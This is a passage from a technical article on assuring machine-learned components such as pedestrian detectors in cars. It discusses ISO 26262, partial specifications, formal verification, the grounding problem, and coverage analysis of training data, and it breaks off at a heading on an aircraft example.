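# Verifying supervised-learning components in safety-critical systems: data assessment, generality of response and repeated formal verification

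## Where the procedure comes from and what it is for

A supervised-learning component of a system gets its input-output behaviour from labelled examples. A common example is the pedestrian detector in a car. People label a large number of camera images as containing a pedestrian or not, and a learning algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down rules for what a pedestrian looks like. If the system can injure someone, the component's makers have to show before release that the component is safe enough. Most accepted ways of showing this for software start from a written specification of correct behaviour, but no complete specification exists for a pedestrian detector.

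One proposed answer is a four-step procedure in which an engineer assesses the data, assesses how far correct behaviour extends beyond the training examples, mathematically proves chosen properties of the trained model, and repeats that proof at intervals while the system is in service. Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems*, a review of 329 publications, credit the procedure to Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki's *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications* (2019). That attribution fits three of the steps fairly well and the fourth badly. Understanding why requires some background in machine learning and safety engineering.

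### Learning from examples

The engineers want a function F: I → O, where I is the set of possible inputs and O is the set of possible outputs. For the detector, an input is an array of pixel values and the output is "yes" or "no". The engineers have a finite collection of N pairs, each an input with its correct output. The learning algorithm uses these pairs to produce a model that approximates F.

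They normally divide the collection into three. The algorithm learns from the training set. The engineers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and to choose the settings that the algorithm does not learn for itself, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They hold back the test set until the end, and it gives them their estimate of the error rate. A team with 100,000 labelled images might put 70,000 into training and 15,000 into each of the other two. The separation guards against overfitting, in which a model picks up incidental details of its training images and then does worse on new ones. (Safety engineers use "validation" in another sense, for checking that a finished product meets the need it was built for, and the two meanings cause regular confusion in mixed teams.)

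### Hazards, integrity levels and the safety case

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how engineers apply that definition to software. They first list the hazards, meaning events or states of the system that could lead to a crash, and rate the risk of each. They then set a safety goal for each hazard and refine the goals, in stages, into safety requirements on hardware and software. For the detector, the hazard might be that the car drives on towards a person in its path, and the goal that it stops in time. The resulting software requirement might be "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", which is one of Salay and Czarnecki's examples.

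Each hazard also receives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The safety goal has the same level as its hazard, and so does every requirement engineers derive from the goal. The level determines how rigorous the development has to be, including which tests to run, which documents to produce and which design checks to make.

ISO 26262 prescribes methods for developing software, on the principle that enough rigour will bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. It does not set a limit on a measured error rate, which matters a good deal for machine learning. Part 6 of the standard, on software, contains 83 such methods. Some are good practices that prevent faults, and some are fault-tolerance techniques that keep a fault from causing a failure. The core methods are verification, which checks each stage of the design against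 the one before it, and testing, which runs the software and examines the results.

The engineers then assemble a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists the hazards and goals, traces each requirement to the hazard that prompted it, and presents the verification and test results as evidence that the software meets the requirements. An assessor should be able to trace any hazard through to the code.

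ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A detector that runs as built but still misses a pedestrian fits better under a companion document, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise from the limits of sensors and algorithms when nothing has broken. Salay and Czarnecki found that the 2019 version of ISO 21448 emphasized testing much more than verification, so it was of limited help with the missing specification.

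### Why ordinary software verification falls short

Traceability from hazard to code fails at the software requirement. A requirement such as "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" depends on a definition of a pedestrian, and every definition has exceptions. For example, a definition that specifies two legs, two arms and a standing posture leaves out a person in a wheelchair. In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki treat this lack of a specification as the first of two obstacles to assurance.

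A training set records correct outputs only for the inputs it contains, so it cannot replace a specification, which constrains the output for every input in a possibly infinite set. Even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has about 10 to the power 24,082 possible values, and 70,000 training images are a negligible fraction of these. Most of those values are visual noise that no camera will record, but nobody has a way to list the ones that matter. Training does not verify the model either. It makes the model agree with the training set, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm, and guarantees nothing beyond that. Dangerous situations also tend to be rare, so the data may contain few of them, and the streets change after the cameras have finished recording.

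The other obstacle is that people cannot read the model. An inspector can find bad logic in a conventional program by reading it line by line. But a neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and an inspector who studies them learns very little about why the network accepts one shape and rejects another. This rules out manual inspection and walk-throughs, and it hampers automated analysis because somebody still has to interpret the results.

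ISO 26262 and machine-learning practice also conflict over known errors. Suppose the detector misses 20 pedestrians in a test set of 10,000 images that each contain one. A machine-learning team would report 99.8% recall and might consider that a good result. Under ISO 26262, as Salay and Czarnecki read it, each of the 20 misses is a serious software failure that needs careful individual assessment, at every ASIL. The standard allows a very low rate of random hardware failures because nobody can eliminate them, whereas programmers can in principle fix every software error on a known input. Developers often cannot do this with a learned model, because retraining it to fix one case may break another. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose setting a maximum acceptable error rate that depends on the ASIL, and adding protection elsewhere in the architecture if the component cannot meet that rate.

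#### How much of the standard survives

The 2018 report puts numbers on the two obstacles. For each ASIL, written a, and for each group of methods (verification or testing), it computes a score:

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) ÷ Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods m in the group. The weight R(m, a) is 1 if ISO 26262 recommends the method at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still apply the method under the condition in question and 0 if they cannot. The score is the share of recommended methods that remains usable, with highly recommended ones counting double.

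The standard's four error-handling mechanisms illustrate the arithmetic, although they belong to fault tolerance and are not used in the published scores. At ASIL D, static recovery has a weight of 1, graceful degradation 2, independent parallel redundancy 2 and error-correcting codes 1, for a total of 6. If some condition made redundancy unusable, the score would be 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. At ASIL C, redundancy has a weight of only 1, so the same loss would give a score of 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80.

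Salay and Czarnecki averaged the scores over the four ASILs. The standard deviations, in brackets, show that the level makes almost no difference.

| Condition | Verification methods still applicable | Testing methods still applicable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 0.50 (0.0) | 0.52 (0.03) |
| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 0.26 (0.01) | 0.97 (0.01) |

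Without a specification, about half of the testing methods and half of the verification methods cannot be used. A lack of interpretability rules out about three quarters of the verification methods but hardly affects testing, because a tester only needs to run the model and compare its output with the right answer.

A neural pedestrian detector has both problems, a combination the table does not cover. A method ruled out by one missing property is still ruled out when a second is missing, so based on the published figures, at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods could remain usable.

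The scores warrant some caution. They rest on Salay and Czarnecki's judgement of each method, and the report does not print the individual judgements, so an assessor cannot recalculate the table or dispute a particular entry. They refer to the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which a second edition replaced in 2018. They also count whether a method is applicable, not how many faults it would find, so a requirements-based test scores as applicable even if it exercises a small part of the input space.

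Salay and Czarnecki misstate one of these figures in the introduction to the 2019 paper. Citing the 2018 report, they write that up to three quarters of the verification methods and half of the testing methods depend on having a specification. The testing figure agrees with the table, but the table attributes the loss of three quarters of the verification methods to a lack of interpretability, and the loss of half to a missing specification.

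#### When to use a learned component at all

To avoid the problem where possible, Salay and Czarnecki first propose a decision gate at the start of development. If engineers can specify a safety requirement completely, they must program the function rather than have it learned. For example, they could program "detect obstacles within 10 meters" using radar or laser ranging with ordinary signal processing. This stricter requirement may be all that a braking function needs, since every pedestrian is an obstacle, but it would not be enough for a car that has to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

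For components that pass the gate, they ask for two documents in place of the missing specification. The first sets requirements on the data, and the second gives the strongest available partial specification, a formal constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy but that does not determine every output. The four-step procedure starts from these documents.

### The four steps and the paper behind them

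The 2019 paper, which Springer published in the SAFECOMP workshop proceedings, is mainly about partial specifications and where in development they can help. It contains no four-step method under that name. Salay and Czarnecki draw the development of a supervised-learning component as nine activities: selecting the model type, creating the dataset, verifying the dataset, choosing settings, training, assessing generalisation, verifying the model, operating it, and verifying it at run time. Judging by their names, four of these are checks, and they correspond to the review's four steps.

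| Step as Silva Neto and colleagues word it | Nearest activity in the 2019 paper | What Salay and Czarnecki describe |
|---|---|---|
| "assessing databases used in the learning process" | Dataset verification | Confirming that the labelled examples satisfy the partial specification |
| "assessing how general the AI response is to input stimuli" | Generalisation assessment | Trying the trained model on the validation set, and changing the settings if it does poorly |
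| "formally verifying the AI models" | Model verification | Measuring performance on the test set, deriving further tests from the specification, searching for counterexamples, and formal proof |
| "repeating such formal verification periodically during the system operation" | Model run-time verification | Checking the component's outputs against the partial specification while the system works |

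The first row is a fair match. On the second, the review adds that the paper gives example techniques for every step. This somewhat overstates the paper, because Salay and Czarnecki list no way of using a partial specification in generalisation assessment. They put the techniques that would serve this purpose, such as changing an image in ways that should not change the answer, under model verification. The review describes the third step more narrowly than the paper, which treats formal proof as one technique among several.

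The fourth row describes two different activities. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model satisfies a property for every input in a defined set, including inputs that no one has yet seen. A runtime check tests whether a single output breaks a rule. If the detector labels an object ten feet tall as a pedestrian, a runtime check can raise an alarm and put the car into a safe state, but it doesn't show whether the detector will label the next object correctly. When Salay and Czarnecki grade the strength of each technique, they give proof the grade "guarantee" and run-time verification the weaker grade "evidence".

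In the 2019 paper, they do not propose repeating formal verification on a schedule. They come closest when they remark that monitoring in operation may reveal problems and lead to changes in the model. A changed model would presumably go through verification again, but the change would be the trigger, rather than a schedule. Their 2018 report has the same design, with a check on outputs during operation and an intervention when one violates the partial specification. Periodic formal verification is therefore an interpretation by Silva Neto and colleagues in their review, and a safety case that includes it should cite them.

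This reading probably comes partly from the context in which it appears. Silva Neto and colleagues discuss the paper in a passage on continuing assurance until a system leaves service. They consider this most important for systems that keep learning in operation, because new learning can undermine the arguments that justified release. Re-verification clearly makes sense for those systems. The case for it is less clear when a model stays fixed after release, because a sound proof remains valid for the same property and inputs, so repeating it adds nothing unless something has changed.

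Even with this correction, the four steps form a usable sequence in which each addresses a weakness left by the one before. However, reviewers condensed them from a conceptual paper that reports no case study.

### What the general standards ask for

Current standards cover data assessment more clearly than the other steps. For road vehicles, the most specific document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The August 2024 draft has a clause on data that includes general requirements. The published scope does not mention formal verification.

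ISO 26262 lists formal verification as one of eight methods for verifying the design and implementation of a software unit, and the ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each. Salay and Czarnecki consider the verification requirement broadly applicable to learned components, provided someone solves the interpretability problem. The clearest support for assurance during operation is in ANSI/UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous vehicles. Silva Neto and colleagues describe it as the first formal standard aimed at continuous assurance through a system's life, and add that it mostly avoids guidance on particular technologies. A manufacturer can cite it to support continued checking, but would have to justify periodic formal proof as its own choice of method.

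ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October it registered two parts of a successor series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain the definitions, and Part 2 the general requirements, in a form independent of any AI technique. Detailed requirements for machine learning are left to later parts. Work on a separate report on methods and metrics for evaluating vehicle AI safety began in June 2026.

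Outside the car industry, the general reference is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It surveys risk factors, methods and processes, but as the certification company Nemko points out, technical reports are not binding. The report's intended successor, TS 22440, sets requirements in Part 1, including requirements on methods and techniques. Part 3 gives examples of application, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026.

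Aviation is further from having a finished standard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a roadmap in 2020 that, according to Silva Neto and colleagues, aimed to have the first safety-critical AI systems certified by 2025. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been working on guidance for aircraft equipment that contains machine learning. The guidance is numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The committee's slides at that time gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's working-group page lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

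## Writing a partial specification

Salay and Czarnecki ask for a partial specification instead of a complete one. It consists of separate constraints, or clauses. For them, the strongest available specification is the one that leaves the least for machine learning to define. Later steps check the data and the model against the clauses, so a wrong clause causes problems in those steps too.

In *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications* (2019), Salay and Czarnecki argue that a specification should have an exact formal meaning, allow automated reasoning, and show a reader which cases it covers and which it does not. Its language should also leave room for uncertainty and suit the type of input. It is hard to meet all these requirements at once for camera images.

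### Forms a clause can take

Most clauses have a precondition and a postcondition. Writing x for a single input, the general form is:

for every x: pre(x) ⇒ post(x, F(x))

The precondition selects some inputs, and the postcondition limits the outputs for them. A complete specification permits exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one may permit several but must permit at least one. Programs that verify neural networks take queries of almost the same form. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the standard problem as deciding whether P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)) holds for every x, where f is the trained network.

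For a component that answers "yes" or "no", engineers can write clauses from conditions on membership of the class. A sufficient condition S guarantees membership, and a necessary condition N is one that every member meets:

S(x) ⇒ F(x) = yes

F(x) = yes ⇒ N(x)

Therefore, F(x) = no for any input that fails N. Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition for a pedestrian is that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture. Their necessary condition is that the object is less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall.

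Breaking these two clauses creates different hazards. If the detector breaks the standing-figure clause, it misses a standing person, and the car may keep driving towards them. The car may also brake hard for no reason, with another vehicle close behind, if the detector breaks the 8-foot clause and mistakes something like a tall road sign for a person.

An invariant is a change to the input that must leave the output unchanged. If F is the component and g is the change, then F(g(x)) = F(x) for every input x. An equivariant pairs the change g with a matching change g′ in the output, so that F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)). For example, if a component draws a box around each pedestrian, rotating the image by 90 degrees should rotate the boxes by 90 degrees too. These clauses are attractive because engineers can write them without defining what a pedestrian is.

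Invariants need limits. One of Salay and Czarnecki's examples is an invariant that moves the content of the image one pixel to the right. If the image is 100 pixels wide and each move fills the empty column with black, any image is entirely black after 100 moves. If no single move may change the answer, the detector has to give every image the same answer it gives a black one, so only a detector that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" satisfies the clause. The 2019 paper avoids this by requiring g to be reversible. For instance, pixels that leave on the right could come back on the left, but that cuts a pedestrian at the edge in half. A usable version needs a precondition, such as that the whole figure stays inside the frame, which again requires defining a figure.

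Similarly, a little snow should not stop the detector from finding a pedestrian, but enough snow hides everything. Salay and Czarnecki call such cases quasi-invariants and do not say where the limit lies. One way to set it is by human eyesight, so that if a human driver can still detect the object after the change, the component should too. The literature survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) describes work by Hu and colleagues on this principle. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) applies the same idea to reliability requirements for machine vision. Developers can measure the limit by showing people altered images. However, a car that only matches human sight will still miss pedestrians whom drivers miss at night.

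Some knowledge applies only to groups of cases, such as a known distribution of pedestrians' heights. It can't show that any one answer is wrong, but it can show that something is wrong with a dataset or a month of detections. Suppose a survey finds that 1 in 100 pedestrians in the operating domain uses a wheelchair. A training set with 20,000 pedestrians should include about 200 wheelchair users. If it has 12, it breaks this probabilistic constraint even if every label is correct.

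A contextual constraint depends on what surrounds the object. For instance, a pedestrian must be within a stated distance of the road and not inside a shop window. Checking this requires a wider description of the scene than the detector's input and output. The 2019 paper also suggests default rules for exceptions (pedestrians usually have two legs, but some have one or none) and hierarchies of classes, so that a component unsure about "pedestrian" can fall back on "dynamic object".

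*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) ties the required performance to explicit operating conditions. In its example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, under all the conditions on a separate list. Testers can then evaluate the model on one part of the list at a time.

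### Trying the clauses on hard cases

Before checking a detector against these clauses, engineers should check the clauses against cases where they already know the right answer.

| Object | Right answer | Standing-figure clause | 8-foot clause | A detector that obeys both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | Yes | Requires yes | Allows either | Is correct |
| Wheelchair user | Yes | Allows either | Allows either | May miss every one |
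| Mannequin in a shop window | No | Requires yes | Allows either | Gives a false alarm |
| Person on stilts, 9 feet tall | Yes | Requires yes | Requires no | Cannot exist |

Both clauses are true for a wheelchair user, but neither restricts the detector's answer, so a detector that missed every wheelchair user could still be proved to satisfy both. Engineers could add a sufficient clause for a seated figure between two large wheels, but that clause would have its own exceptions.

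The standing-figure clause is false for mannequins. A detector that could tell a mannequin from a person would fail verification, and the engineers might retrain it until it reported mannequins as people. They could add "and not in a shop window" to the precondition, but the specification would then no longer require the detector to find a person in a glass bus shelter if the software misclassified the shelter as a shop window. A false alarm about something off the road may be the lesser problem, so a developer could reasonably keep the clause and record the exception.

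The person on stilts is a more serious case because a clause meant to prevent false alarms requires the component to miss a pedestrian. The two clauses also contradict each other. A partial specification must allow at least one output for every legal input, but taken literally, these clauses allow none for this input, so together they are not a valid specification. Salay and Czarnecki mention the stilts case and say that both conditions hold only with high likelihood. That makes the clauses true but harder to prove, since traditional software verification, as the 2019 paper acknowledges, rarely handles probabilistic properties. It would be better to give the standing-figure clause priority and apply the 8-foot clause only to objects without the body parts of a standing person.

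The harm from a false clause depends on how the engineers use it. If the clause only causes a test to fail, somebody will probably look at the image and notice that the detector was right. But Salay and Czarnecki also describe a "gated" design, in which a conventional program applies the clauses first and passes only the undecided cases to the learned model. With the 8-foot clause in the gate, the program would reject the person on stilts before the image reached the model.

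### The grounding problem

All of this assumes that software can tell whether an image contains two legs. Salay and Czarnecki express the standing-figure condition in first-order logic. With the body parts numbered p1 to p6, their formula amounts to:

Ped1(x) ≡ Object(x) ∧ ∃ p1, …, p6 ∈ x : Head(p6) ∧ Torso(p5) ∧ Arm(p3) ∧ Arm(p4) ∧ p3 ≠ p4 ∧ Leg(p1) ∧ Leg(p2) ∧ p1 ≠ p2 ∧ Connected(p1, …, p5)

(The formula is looser than the sentence it stands for. It leaves the head out of "Connected" and drops the standing posture, so a headless dummy with a head on the floor beside it would qualify.)

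The formula replaces one undefined word, "pedestrian", with four others. Its input x is an array of pixel values, and nobody can define "leg" over pixels any more completely than "pedestrian", because coats cover legs, one leg hides the other, and a pair of posts can look much the same. This is the grounding problem. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the related point that if people could state what correctness means for a neural network, they probably would not need the network.

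There are several ways around the problem, and each leaves something unproved.

#### Part-based models

Salay and Czarnecki suggest a specification language closer to the image. A deformable part model represents a body as a jointed frame, and a program can check whether an array of pixels fits that frame. They accept the model as a specification because people can read the frame. However, developers train the model partly from examples, so nobody has proved that what it marks as a leg is a leg.

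In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) attached small models to the inner layers of two existing detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, and trained the small models to mark eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. They then checked whether the detectors satisfied the rule that body parts belong to a person, since a leg marked where no person was detected suggests that the detector missed somebody.

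The marked body parts matched the reference regions poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap for legs was 0.33 with Mask R-CNN and 0.31 with EfficientDet D1, and for wrists it was 0.18 and 0.15. Breaches of the rule still helped to pick out images with missed people, scoring between 0.62 and 0.70, where guessing scores 0.5. That is useful for finding errors but much too weak to base a proof on. Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that a breach is not always an error and that assumptions about anatomy may make the resulting guarantees unfair, since a rule about two legs gives less protection to people who have one.

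#### Learned characterisers

Another option is to replace the missing definition with a second trained classifier. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that turns camera images into the next waypoint and direction for a car to follow. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a constraint on pixels, so they used images labelled by people to train a small network, the input property characteriser, which takes its inputs from one of the main network's last layers.

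If h is the characteriser and n is the values in that layer, the verifier checks whether any n gives h(n) = 1 and makes the remaining layers produce a far-left output. If no such n exists, the property holds for every image that h classes as a right bend. The verifier handles only the last few layers, so the method can work on networks too large to verify whole.

The proof depends on two conditions. One is that n stays within the range that the training data produced. Cheng and colleagues set this limit because unlimited values would allow images that no camera produces. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, the proof assumes that they stay in that range, and a monitor in the car has to raise a warning when they leave it.

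The other condition is that h identifies right bends correctly. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend and h misses it. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network's output is safe on any right bends in the training data that h missed. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 images show right bends and h misses 60 of them. Then γ is about 0.6%, and the guarantee holds with a probability of about 99.4%. But h misses 3% of the right bends, which is the more relevant figure for a hazard that arises only on right bends.

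Using data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, Cheng and colleagues conditionally proved the far-left property for the Audi network. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on a right bend, and they suspected that this failure reflected a real limitation of the network. The characteriser for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They attribute this to the network's last layers discarding information that the steering output does not need. If so, no characteriser attached to those layers could recover it.

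The labels are another weak point. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. A right bend may be easier to label than a web page, but people will still disagree about how sharp a bend must be to count as "strong".

#### Concepts from vision-language models

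*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes the meanings of words from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, so engineers do not have to label images for each concept. One of its clauses, predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears, requires "wheels" to be more strongly present than "ears" in any image that the classifier labels a truck. However, the proofs are sound only relative to the learned map between images and concepts, and Mangal and colleagues found images on which that map and CLIP led to different answers. They also had to approximate the set of realistic images, because nobody knows how to define it mathematically. A follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), uses the concepts to locate faults and to detect errors during operation, not for proof.

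Newer vision-language models are still poor at detecting missing parts. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made 452 edited photographs of everyday objects, each missing one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar. They asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models correctly answered "no" for 40% to 70% of the images, while people did so for 98%. CLIP was not among the nine, and the benchmark does not cover human limbs, so the figures do not transfer directly to pedestrians. But a developer who relies on such a model to check for "two legs" first needs to measure how well it detects a missing leg.

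#### Simulators and generators

A simulator avoids the recognition problem, because the program that draws the scene also decides where the pedestrian stands. A clause can then refer to the program's settings:

for every θ in Θ: F(render(θ)) = yes

Here θ is a list of settings, such as the weather and the person's height, clothing and distance, and Θ is the set of these lists that put a pedestrian in clear view within 10 metres. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses an example of this type, a learned pedestrian detector with a conventional braking controller, partly because engineers can state the safety requirements explicitly and check them in a simulator.

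The clause has an exact meaning only for simulated images. Nobody has proved that the detector responds the same way to real camera images, and Θ includes wheelchair users only if somebody modelled them. Replacing the simulator with a learned image generator adds another doubt, because the generator's images may not match its settings.

#### Specifying the whole system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) argue in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that formally specifying the learned component may be unnecessary. They would specify the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving, and use only a "likely specification" of the component for testing. This works well for braking, but the component still needs its own clauses because ISO 26262 requires safety requirements for each software function whose failure could violate a higher-level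 safety requirement. Engineers also need to know what the detector should have done when the car gets too close.

### Tracing clauses to hazards

A clause supports a safety case only if it traces to a hazard. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the general method, in which engineers analyse how the component could contribute to each hazard and derive its requirements from that analysis. Little detailed guidance exists on doing this for learned components. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few concrete solutions for traceability and consider it difficult to define how much partial specification is enough. They recommend satisfaction arguments, which are written explanations of why meeting a lower-level requirement also meets the one above it.

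Without an agreed threshold, an assessor can still check adequacy by working in both directions. Starting from the hazards, the assessor writes beside each dangerous behaviour the clause that forbids it. Then, for each clause, the assessor records its hazard, its known exceptions and the method that grounds its terms. For the pedestrian detector, part of the result might be:

| Dangerous behaviour | Clause that forbids it | What other evidence must cover |
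|---|---|---|
| Misses a standing person in full view | Standing-figure clause | Errors in recognising the body parts |
| Misses a wheelchair user, or someone half hidden by a parked car | None | Enough such cases in the data, with a separate miss rate for each group |
| Loses a pedestrian when snow starts | Quasi-invariant, up to a stated density of snow | What the car does in heavier snow |
| Brakes for a tall road sign | 8-foot clause, for objects without a standing person's body parts | Errors in measuring height, and false alarms from shorter objects |
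| Finds a pedestrian in one frame and loses them in the next | None, because each clause concerns a single moment | Tests on video and on the whole braking function |

The assessor also needs to know how many pedestrians each clause covers. Suppose that in a representative sample of 10,000 pedestrians, 6,200 are standing in full view with all their limbs visible. The standing-figure clause covers those 62%. Even with a perfect proof of that clause, the other 3,800 still have to be assessed with data and testing. If the detector misses 1% of those 3,800, it misses 38 people, so its overall miss rate is at least 0.38%.

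Salay and Czarnecki require the partial specification and the data requirements to together cover the input domain adequately. The data requirements must therefore name the groups that no clause in the specification covers, such as wheelchair users and half-hidden pedestrians. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) proposes a more systematic way to list such groups, which is to extract a widely accepted benchmark for a concept such as "pedestrian" and use it to find gaps in the dataset and the trained model.

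## Assessing the training and test data

The partial specification does not cover some pedestrians, such as wheelchair users. If the training set contains no wheelchair users, the detector will probably miss many of them, and if the test set contains none either, the measured error rate will not reflect these misses.

Data assessment means checking the training, validation and test sets against stated requirements. A team writes the requirements, divides the operating domain into factors, measures how well the data cover them, weights the gaps by risk, audits the labels, checks where the data came from, and confirms that the sets are independent of each other. The order matters because a team can't measure coverage before choosing the factors, and if it audits the labels first, it will have to audit again after collecting more images.

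### Stating the requirements

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) names four properties that a data set for a safety-critical component should have. For each property, the table adds a requirement that an assessor could check, with illustrative figures.

| Property | Meaning | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data match the intended use. German road signs are not relevant to a car for British roads | All images come from the production camera, at its mounting height, on roads inside the operating domain |
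| Complete | The data cover the operating domain, including combinations of conditions | Every feasible pair of conditions appears in at least 50 images from at least 10 drives |
| Balanced | No class or group is too small beside the others | At least 1% of the pedestrians are wheelchair users |
| Accurate | Measurements and labels are correct | Annotators missed at most 0.1% of pedestrians within 30 metres |

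Assessing completeness requires comparing the data with the outside world, whereas assessing balance only requires comparing parts of the data with each other. A set with equal numbers of images with and without pedestrians is balanced, but it is far from complete if every image was taken in daylight.

Each number needs a written justification that traces back to a hazard. An assessor cannot check a requirement for "enough wheelchair users", and "1%" is little better unless the team can explain where the figure comes from.

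The requirements should also cover faults elsewhere in the system. Ashmore and colleagues count a fly on the camera lens as part of the operating domain, because it comes from the environment, and a cracked lens as part of a separate "failure domain". For each fault, the team has to decide whether the data must include it or whether another safeguard, such as a self-test that switches off a broken camera, will keep the affected images from reaching the detector.

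### Dividing the operating domain into factors

Car and aircraft engineers call the operating domain the operational design domain, or ODD. They cannot list every situation in it, so they describe it with a few factors, each with a few values. Car makers often use the classification tree method, in which each branch splits a condition into its possible values. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues for more general structures, on the grounds that an operating domain is too complex for a tree.

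Suppose the team settles on five factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Day, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Place | Marked crossing, junction, open road |
| Visibility of the person | Full view, partly hidden, mostly hidden |
| Kind of pedestrian | Standing adult, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle |

The factors should come first from the hazard analysis and the planned use, and only then from what the existing data record. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), on planning data sets for urban driving, starts with the scenarios that the data should capture, then derives operating conditions, looks for what existing data sets lack, and plans new recordings. Its basic description of the domain has six layers, which mostly concern the outside world, so it adds a second scheme for the vehicle's own capabilities. The vehicle matters because algorithms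 trained on passenger-car images can work less well when the camera position is different.

*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues that an assessor can use to test the list of factors. One measures how much of the operating domain the recorded scenarios cover, and the other measures how much of the recorded driving fits the listed categories. If the recordings include people on horseback, for instance, and no value of any factor describes them, the list needs another value. Neither measure can detect a condition that is missing from both the list and the recordings. Accident reports are a better place to look for such conditions.

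### Measuring coverage

The five factors give 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 432 full combinations. A set of 20,000 images would average 46 images per combination, but most real images show clear weather in daylight, so many combinations will have no images. Pairs of values are more manageable because there are only 115 of them across the ten pairs of factors. For example, weather and kind of pedestrian have four values each, so they give 4 × 4 = 16 pairs.

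To find empty pairs, the team counts the images for every two factors in a table like this one:

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,100 | 2,300 | 310 | 420 | 12,130 |
| Dusk | 1,450 | 380 | 45 | 0 | 1,875 |
| Night | 4,600 | 1,120 | 95 | 180 | 5,995 |
| Total | 15,150 | 3,800 | 450 | 600 | 20,000 |

No image shows snow at dusk, although the separate totals look adequate, at 600 images of snow and 1,875 of dusk. If snow were as common at dusk as at other times, about 56 images would show both (600 × 1,875 ÷ 20,000), so chance does not explain their absence. Perhaps the recording crews stopped work earlier in winter. Fog at dusk also fails the requirement of 50 images, but only narrowly.

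If every other pair has images, pairwise coverage is 114 out of 115, or 99.1%. The team can either record images of snow at dusk or exclude that condition from the operating domain. Excluding it is justified only if the car can recognise the condition and stop relying on the detector.

Full pairwise coverage is still a weak requirement. Sixteen well-chosen images can cover all 115 pairs while leaving 416 of the 432 combinations empty, so the example requirement also sets a minimum number of images and drives. Even with thousands of images, the data might include wheelchair users at dusk, wheelchair users in rain, and rain at dusk, but no wheelchair user in rain at dusk. Checking triples would reveal this gap, but there are 387 of them to check. Counting combinations will not reveal a problem with something that is not a factor, such as the dirt on the lens.

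There is some evidence that covering every pair of values can be enough for training. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 64 robot tasks, in which 16 training tasks contained every pair of instruction values exactly once. The success rate on tasks outside the training set was 78.2%, compared with 78.6% overall after training on all 64. Small training sets that included each individual value still gave poor results, so the pairs seem to have mattered. However, longer tasks may need higher-order combinations, and a 78% success rate is far below what a braking function requires. The experiment also provides little evidence about how many combinations a test set needs, because tests are meant to find the combinations that fail.

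#### An aircraft example

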